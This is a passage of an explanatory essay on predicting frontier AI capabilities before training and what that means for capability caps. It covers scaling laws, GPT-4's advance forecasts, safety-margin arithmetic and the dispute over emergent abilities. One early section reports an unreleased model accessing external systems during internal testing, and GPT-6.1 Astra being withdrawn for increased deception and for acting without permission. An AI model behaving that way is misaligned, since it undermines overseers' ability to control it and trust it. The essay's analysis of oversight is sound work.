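# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training, and what this means for capability caps

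## What a capability cap requires developers to know before training

A capability cap is a rule that forbids AI developers to train any system beyond a stated level of ability until they have met a stated safety condition. The rule must specify a measure of ability, a numerical limit on that measure, and what would justify raising the limit. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He did not name a first limit or a date for one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)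 contains a looser version of a cap. Companies that sign it commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable.

The safety condition depends on assurance, meaning the tests, monitoring and arguments a developer uses to show that a system of a given ability is safe enough. The most ambitious form of assurance is the safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Developers therefore have to estimate the highest level of capability at which assurance holds, and any error in that estimate carries over to a cap based on it.

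### Why the rule applies to training as well as release

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Crash-testing a car before it is sold is early enough, because a car mainly endangers the people who use it. With an AI model, outsiders may steal the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and employees may misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended while staff use it internally, or even during training. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent misuse by employees or harm from unintended goals during training and internal use.

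METR also points out that a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model from the public, and can stop its own staff from using it. Halting a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist and someone could still steal them. Under the EU code, companies protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. But deletion is only a partial remedy, because a developer deletes a model only after noticing that something is wrong with it, and deletion doesn't undo anything that happened before then.

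Two episodes at OpenAI illustrate the point. In August 2026 the company disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor and had pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training. OpenAI withdrew the model because of its behaviour, not its level of ability, so the episode isn't evidence about forecasting, but it does illustrate that the base model still exists after a decision against release.

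Under a release rule, a developer can build a model, measure it and then decide whether to release it. Under a cap on training, measuring after building is too late, because a model that measures above the cap is already a breach. To obey the cap, developers would need to know at least roughly what a model will be able to do before they train it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that they often learn this only after they have built the model. METR also wants laboratories to forecast the capabilities of future models and to avoid developing any that their safeguards cannot handle.

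### From computation to hazard

A frontier model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Developers also save copies of the model part-way through training, called checkpoints, which they can test before continuing.

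Developers measure pretraining by loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held out from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1 gives an error of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 1.0 is a perplexity of about 2.72, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.72 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.8 is a perplexity of about 2.23.

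Loss is of little direct use for judging risks such as cyberattacks. A model's downstream capability is what it can do on tasks people care about. This depends partly on elicitation, which means drawing out what a trained model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation at the time of use. A forecast used for a cap therefore has to work from computation and data to loss, then to test scores, then to real-world hazard, and error can enter at every stage.

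Before a run starts, the developer knows how much computation and data it plans to use. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters (its weights) and 2 trillion tokens of data takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, so forecasters compare runs that use different methods by their effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic improvements. This adjustment is an estimate, and the developer may also change its plans by using better data or training for longer.

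Loss follows from computation by a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss or a test score to model size, data or computation. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where C is computation, E is a floor that no amount of computation can beat, and researchers fit a and b (usually along with E) to smaller runs. To put invented numbers in it, let E be 0.5, let b be 0.05, and let one unit of computation give a loss of 1.0. Ten units then shrink the part above the floor from 0.50 to about 0.45, and the loss comes to about 0.95. This is the best-established link in the chain. Its weak spot is the floor, since Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know how much of its evaluation text is inherently unpredictable.

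Predicting a model's test score from its loss is much less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues found part of the reason by studying multiple-choice tests in five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability that a model assigned to the correct answer tracked training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the answers offered, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The correlation weakens because these measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, and that a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct answer improves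 from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

The study used small models and simple tests, and it covers only one of several mechanisms. Post-training and elicitation can raise a score without changing the loss. Pachocki notes, for example, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A capability may also be emergent, meaning that it is near zero in smaller models and appears in larger ones without having been predicted from them. A curve fitted to the smaller models would then have no trend to extrapolate.

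A test score alone does not show how dangerous a model is. Under the EU code, companies first evaluate the model, then work out how harm could come about in specific scenarios, and then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Two models with the same score on a hacking test can pose very different risks, depending on who has access to them, what safeguards surround them and how well the likely targets defend themselves. If developers misjudge these risks, they will set the cap at the wrong score even if they forecast the model's score correctly.

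### A forecast for a run and a trend over time

A capability cap has to distinguish between two things that people call forecasts. A forecast for a run predicts what one planned model will score, based on the computation, data and methods that its developer plans to use. A trend over time is a line through the scores of past models, plotted by date and extended to predict what the best model will score next year, without considering any particular developer's plans.

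Only the error in a company's forecast of its own model shows how well it could have kept under a cap, so a model that scores far above the public trend is weak evidence that caps are unworkable. Suppose the trend points to a best score of 50 in June, and a company using far more computation than usual forecasts 62 for its own model and gets 61. Outsiders see a jump of 11 points above the trend, but the company was off by only one point and could have obeyed a cap. If the trend had instead stood at 60, and the company had forecast 50 and got 61, outsiders would have noticed nothing unusual, even though the company had overshot its own forecast by 11 points.

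Trends can also help companies prepare safeguards in time. The EU code calls for each company to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. But a company can't tell from such an estimate whether its next training run will stay below the cap.

### The arithmetic of the safety margin

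Because forecasts miss, a developer needs a safety margin, a distance between the forecast or measured capability and the cap that is there to absorb error. Take invented numbers again. Assurance holds for models that score up to 60 on some 100-point test of dangerous ability, and the developer's forecasts have a standard error of 7 points, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. If misses fall evenly on both sides, a run with a forecast of exactly 60 has an even chance of ending above 60. With a margin of two standard errors the developer may start only runs with a forecast of 46 or below:

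60 − 2 × 7 = 46

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a training run with a predicted score two standard errors below a cap of 60 has about a 2.3 percent chance of ending above the cap. Each additional point of standard error lowers the highest permitted prediction by two points.

| Standard error of the forecast | Two-error margin | Highest permitted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
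| 7 | 14 | 46 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 |

The benefit of reducing an error depends on how large it is relative to the others. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a total error of 7 points could result from errors of 2 points from changes to the plan, 3 from the loss forecast and 6 from the step between loss and score (4 + 9 + 36 = 49). Halving the error in the loss forecast would then reduce the total only to 6.5 points and raise the permitted level from 46 to 47. In this example, nearly all the possible improvement would come from predicting the score from the loss more accurately.

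A developer has to estimate the standard error from past forecasts, and frontier runs are few. Five past forecasts that suggest an error of 7 points are statistically compatible with a true error of anything from about 4 to about 20, which would put the permitted level anywhere from 52 down to 20. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If twenty runs are each forecast to reach the permitted 46, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one ends above 60 is about 37 percent. A margin for random error doesn't protect against forecasts that are always too low. If elicitation after training regularly adds 5 points that the forecasts leave out, the developer has to subtract those first, which lowers the permitted level from 46 to 41. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks for a margin that reflects much of this, including the historical accuracy of similar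 assessments, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and improvements made after the assessment.

How many standard errors to keep as a margin depends on how much worse it is to overshoot the cap than to forbid a harmless run. An overshoot produces a model that the developer cannot vouch for, with the dangers that METR describes. If the developer forbids a harmless run, it goes without that model for a while and can try again once its forecasts or its assurance improve. The delay can still be expensive, especially for a company whose rivals keep no margin. Suppose that an overshoot is R times as bad as a needless prohibition. Starting the run then makes sense only if the chance of overshooting is below 1/(1 + R). For R = 40 that is 2.4 percent, close to the two-error margin. For R = 5 it is 17 percent, and a margin of about one standard error would do, which lets the developer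 go up to 53. Data on scaling cannot settle disagreements about R, and someone who thinks an overshoot could be catastrophic will want a far larger value.

### Three ways to obey a cap

The most direct approach is to forecast the capability itself. The developer predicts the planned run's test score, allows for the margin, and starts training only if the result is within the cap. Whether this works depends on how accurate such forecasts have been, especially for the abilities that worry people.

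A developer can also test checkpoints during training and stop before the model reaches the cap, so it only has to forecast the capability as far as the next test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies already typically provide for tests during training.

A rule can also cap a measurable proxy instead of capability itself. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for international limits on AI, says that limiting the capabilities of complex and unpredictable software looks virtually impossible, and proposes a hard cap on computation, which is much easier to control. Under its proposal, an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers reach something like provable safety. Pachocki would use perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, along with other measurements. A developer can calculate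 in advance how much computation it will use, and can predict the model's loss fairly well. But whoever sets the cap still has to judge what a model just under it will be able to do, and that judgement has to cover every developer at once.

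## GPT-4: a forecast of loss and coding scores made before training ended

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published forecasts of the model's performance that it had made from much smaller models while GPT-4 was still training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is probably still the best example of forecasting by a leading laboratory. OpenAI made the forecasts largely because developers can't tune a very large run by trial and error. It wanted training methods that behave the same way at every size, and a correct forecast was a sign that it had them. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had used GPT-3.5 as a test run to find bugs, and GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance.

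### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted the following law to the final losses of its smaller models:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

This is the formula from the previous section, where c is the irreducible loss. The constant a sets the size of the loss above c, and b, a negative number, sets how quickly that excess shrinks as computation increases. The smaller models used the same training method as GPT-4, and the largest of them used one ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without looking at partial results, and writes that the prediction matched the final loss "with high accuracy". It published a chart of the fit, but not the constants or the size of the error.

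The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. In a later talk, quoted in the online notes *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff explained that if the test text is too similar to the training data, a change that only improves memorisation will seem to make the model smarter.

The floor is hard to estimate from small runs, and its value affects a forecast made across a ten-thousandfold gap in computation. In an invented example, one small model uses a millionth of the planned computation and reaches a loss of 1.5, and another uses a ten-thousandth and reaches 1.3. A curve with a floor of 0 passes through both points and predicts a final loss of 0.98. Curves with floors of 0.5 and 0.9 also pass through both points, but they predict 1.01 and 1.08. Distinguishing the three curves requires more small runs, spread over a wide range of computation.

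Laws of this kind were three years old by then. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for computation was about 0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11 percent. Their formula had no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. The floor in OpenAI's law comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which treats it as an estimate of how unpredictable the data inherently are. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and split the rest of the loss in two:

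L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited training.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide computation between model size and data. With ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of roughly 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. A model's performance therefore depends on more than the amount of computation, and a law written in terms of C holds only while the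 developer divides computation between model size and data in the same way.

Even with a fixed recipe, the law may not appear if researchers try too few training settings at each model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of settings they tried at each size. They saw no law with 4 settings, one that extrapolated poorly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in computation grows. OpenAI's success across a 10,000-fold gap probably owes as much to its two years of engineering as to the formula.

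### The coding forecast

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a capability. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, for suitable sets of problems, the pass rate approximately followed

−mean of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where the mean runs over the problems in the set, and α and k are positive constants. A pass rate of 1 has a logarithm of 0, so the left side shrinks towards 0 as models improve.

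*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a law of the same form from the scaling of loss, with model size in place of computation. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If every token's loss falls towards zero as the same power of model size, so does the sum. For example, a hypothetical model with an average loss of 0.02 per token on a correct answer of 50 tokens has a 37 percent chance of producing it, and halving the loss raises the chance to 61 percent. The derivation needs strong assumptions that real problems will only roughly satisfy, among them that one correct answer is far likelier than any other and that all its tokens improve at the same rate.

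Very low pass rates are hard to measure because a model may need a huge number of attempts to succeed once. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them. The largest model in the fit used a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI published the chart for the third-easiest bucket and calls the predictions for it very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other buckets were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began, but it doesn't say where it registered them.

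OpenAI's text doesn't give the fitted constants, so the extrapolation below uses invented numbers.

| Share of planned computation | −mean log pass rate | Equivalent pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 (measured) | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1/1,000 (measured) | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.71 | 49% |

Between the two measured models, a hundredfold increase in computation halves the value in the middle column, so k is about 0.15. The remaining thousandfold increase is one and a half steps of that size, so it divides 2.0 by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, which gives 0.71. The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second model's value had been 1.9 instead of 2.0, the forecast would be 54 percent, and if it had been 2.1, 45 percent.

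The mean log pass rate also does not determine the ordinary test score. In a bucket of two problems, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same mean log pass rate as 0.3 and 0.3, but the average pass rate is 50 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. OpenAI reports an ordinary HumanEval score of 67.0 percent for GPT-4 but no advance forecast of that score.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law, with a floor added, on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the pass rate on grade-school maths problems of the model trained with the most computation, using models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when the largest of these had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. The error in the negative log pass rate then levelled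 off at around 10 percent, so a true pass rate of 50 percent would be forecast as about 47 or 54 percent. When only smaller models were used, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI extrapolated ten times further than this hundredfold gap, but it used models it had built to scale predictably and problems it had selected, so other developers may not be able to match its result.

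### Hindsight neglect

But OpenAI writes in the same document that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The task was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the contest's organizers, includes a shortened version of the prompt. The model first reads ten examples of someone taking a bet, each with an answer stating whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question asks whether David was right to play a game with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of earning $5, after he played and earned $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so playing was the wrong decision, but a model that has learned from the examples that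 winners decided correctly will answer yes.

Small models did about as well as chance, but larger models, trained with around 10²² operations or more, did worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the larger models spotting the misleading pattern and following it, while the small models could neither spot it nor do the task. GPT-4 then answered well, so extending the curve through the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Scale may not fully explain the improvement, because McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the GPT-4 in OpenAI's chart had already gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not claim to have forecast GPT-4's score on this task, but the method developers use to forecast their own training runs would have failed here.

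Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google had already found reversals like this one in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). They ran the contest's eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computation as any used in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They speculate that each task contains an easier distractor task. On this account, medium-sized models are good enough to do the distractor, and large ones are good enough to ignore it and do the real task. The explanation fits hindsight neglect well, but it doesn't predict how large a model has to be before its performance recovers.

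Most of the newer models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) score almost perfectly on the contest's tasks with misleading examples, including hindsight neglect. This kind of recovery is the dangerous case for a capability cap. If a hazardous skill got worse as small models increased in size, the developer would forecast a low score for the large model and might see no reason to leave a safety margin.

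### How much of this a cap could use

A developer couldn't get the standard error needed to set a safety margin from OpenAI's published GPT-4 forecasts. They cover only one training run, so anything that made GPT-4 unexpectedly strong or weak would have shifted its scores in all six buckets together, and the buckets can't count as six independent tests of the method. In the one miss that OpenAI describes, GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. An error in that direction wouldn't push a model over a cap, but a single miss is very weak evidence about the direction of the next one.

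The selection of problems is a bigger obstacle, I would argue the biggest.

OpenAI could fit its scaling law only to problems that its small models sometimes solved, and small models may show none of the abilities that a cap is meant to limit. For example, a model trained with a thousandth of a frontier model's computation may fail every attempt at a complicated cyberattack, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI published no advance forecast of a dangerous capability for GPT-4. OpenAI says it instead had more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk test the model itself, which can't be done before training.

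*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to find a trend on tasks where small models score zero. The method gives the models hints so that some begin to succeed, and fits accuracy to both computation and the amount of help. Extending the fit to a larger model with no hints gives the forecast. The experiments use mathematics problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so it is still unknown whether the method works for dangerous skills.

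GPT-4's forecasts also covered only pretraining. In 2023 that omission mattered little, at least for exams, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning. A developer whose post-training adds a lot of ability would have to forecast that gain separately.

### Advance forecasts since GPT-4

A cap requires a forecast before the training run starts, but OpenAI made its loss prediction shortly after the start. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. No frontier laboratory seems to have published a comparable advance forecast for a model released in 2025 or 2026, although one could be in a system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release. In the talk quoted in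 *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff still say that test loss is predictable and that their internal code is the best text to measure it on, but the quotations contain no forecast that an outsider could check.

The closest successor to the GPT-4 forecast comes from Marin, a community project that publishes its models and training records. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of its Delphi models, which all share one recipe, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of the largest run. That run used about 300 times the computation of the models used to make the forecast. Marin also forecasts HumanEval scores with a two-step method. The largest Delphi run used 10²³ operations, about a twenty-fifth of what Google had used for PaLM by 2022, so this is good evidence about the method but weaker evidence about frontier models.

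Outsiders can check Marin's work, and some have done so. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's forecasts for seven larger runs were off by an average of 0.0182 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). A standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs was off by an average of 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. The choice of formula can evidently make a large difference to forecast error even when the training recipe stays the same.

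Marin has since registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, a different design that uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion out of 129 billion). According to Liang's post *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch. The summary published with the post reports that the run achieved a lower loss. Developers welcome a lower loss than forecast, but under a cap on loss it would use up part of the safety margin.

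## Sudden jumps on BIG-bench and the dispute over emergence

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding scores only on problems that its small models sometimes solved. On many other tasks, small models do no better than chance, and then a larger model suddenly does well. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or only the way the tasks are scored. For a developer trying to obey a capability cap, how steep a rise is matters less than whether anyone could have predicted it.

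### Abilities that smaller models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As training computation increases, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then rises. They took many of their examples from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on their list.

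One BIG-bench test consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then their scores rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models make the same jump at about 10²³ operations, roughly five times as many. Scores also jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects such as history and law. Models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer score no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ do far better.

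Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show that a flat scaling curve can mislead even a model's developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

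The amount of training computation needed for an ability varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although the PaLM model was trained with less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A limit set at the amount of computation used for GPT-3 or LaMDA would still have allowed the PaLM model to acquire these abilities.

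A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had explained why this should worry policymakers, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their example was three-digit addition, which GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion, while loss fell smoothly over the same range. Because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, they compared forecasting performance on it to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average.

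Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss encourages developers to build large models by making them a safer investment, while unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to anticipate. They call abrupt jumps in ability a significant challenge for safety assurance, since a harmful ability could appear in a large model without existing in any smaller one. They add that developers may be unaware of many of a model's abilities even after training, because nobody has tried the inputs that would reveal them.

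### The argument that scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their argument starts from loss. If a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, then

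chance of full credit ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L·(1 − p)

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. The chance of full credit stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, and the longer the answer, the later and steeper the rise. The same arithmetic applies to any task with steps that must all succeed. Here it is for a task with 30 steps:

| Reliability per step | Expected failed steps | Chance of completing the task |
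|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.12% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-step reliability from 80 to 90 percent halves the number of failed steps but adds only four percentage points to the success rate. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds 70 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would see a model that can't do the task, followed by one that usually can.

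Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The model in the top row completes the task about once in 800 attempts, so it has an 88 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks. A tester would need about 2,400 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the argument on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers as right or wrong, accuracy jumped on the longer answers. When they counted how many tokens of the same answers were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest model beat chance on the right-or-wrong score.

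They then found that over 92 percent of the BIG-bench abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most probable. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice metric, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. They also created jumps deliberately by changing the metric. Small image models get steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grow, but the ability seems to appear suddenly under a metric that counts only reconstructions with an error below some cutoff.

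This is strong evidence about the arithmetic tasks, and probably about many of the others. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the three researchers concede is false, but its curves resemble the published ones. They also write that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, was less careful, reporting that Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models being unpredictable. Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

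Wei and his co-authors had anticipated part of the argument. They measured loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they added that this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would start to rise. I think this limit matters more for a cap. A smooth loss curve shows that models were improving before the jump, but a forecaster still has to work out how much improvement is needed for the scores to rise.

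### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

With multiple-choice questions, even a good forecast of the smooth quantity may not be enough to predict the score. The three researchers behind the mirage paper also worked on a 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues that traced this problem to the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecast of 0.4 for the right answer therefore doesn't determine the score. The model is certain to answer correctly only when the right answer's probability is above 0.5.

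Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern beyond ARC Challenge. In at least 82 percent of their comparisons across twelve benchmarks, the correlation with computation weakened at every step from the log-probability of the right answer to accuracy. With one of the three correlation measures, the share was over 90 percent.

The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it doesn't restore the link. In the example above, where the right answer gets 0.4, the score is 0.48 if the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options and 0.72 if it puts it all on one (lower is better). So a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them had almost as much probability as the right answer, and such changes don't cancel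 out.

A forecaster could try to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. This might work, because the study found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation grows. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether such trends can be fitted and extrapolated.

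### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended emergence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or computation. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve sets of tasks. For the three longest runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they tested checkpoints throughout training.

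Models with equal losses did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the twelve task sets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of grade-school maths problems.

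Du and colleagues next tested whether smooth metrics would remove the jump on MMLU and C-Eval. The average probability of the correct answer still stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement doesn't reflect skill. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about which answer is right. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the questions, and the models achieved that only after passing the threshold. By the same reasoning, they think that only the largest model beat random guessing on four BIG-bench tasks that the mirage paper had presented as smooth, although this depends on a guess about how that paper scaled its Brier scores.

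The reply is convincing for the multiple-choice exams, but it doesn't apply the smooth metrics to the maths problems, where a solution takes several steps and the right-or-wrong score could still be hiding gradual progress. The MMLU jump may also have less to do with knowledge than it seems, because other researchers have traced it to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If so, a developer who relied on the score of a model below the threshold might underestimate what the model knows.

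Other evidence also suggests that loss is the right axis. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied much smaller models and found that the ability to continue a sequence from earlier in the input emerged at about the same loss regardless of model size, except in the model labelled "tiny". In their review of the field, Lourie and colleagues cite a count in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. They conclude that careful metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. They still rely on the finding that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, provided that the pretraining data stay the same.

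This would help a regulator who wanted to cap loss, since a developer couldn't get round the limit by training a smaller model for longer. But the value of 2.2 applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so another company would have to find its own threshold. A small error in locating the threshold also becomes a large one in computation. Take the scaling law

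L(C) = 0.5 + 0.5·C^(−0.05)

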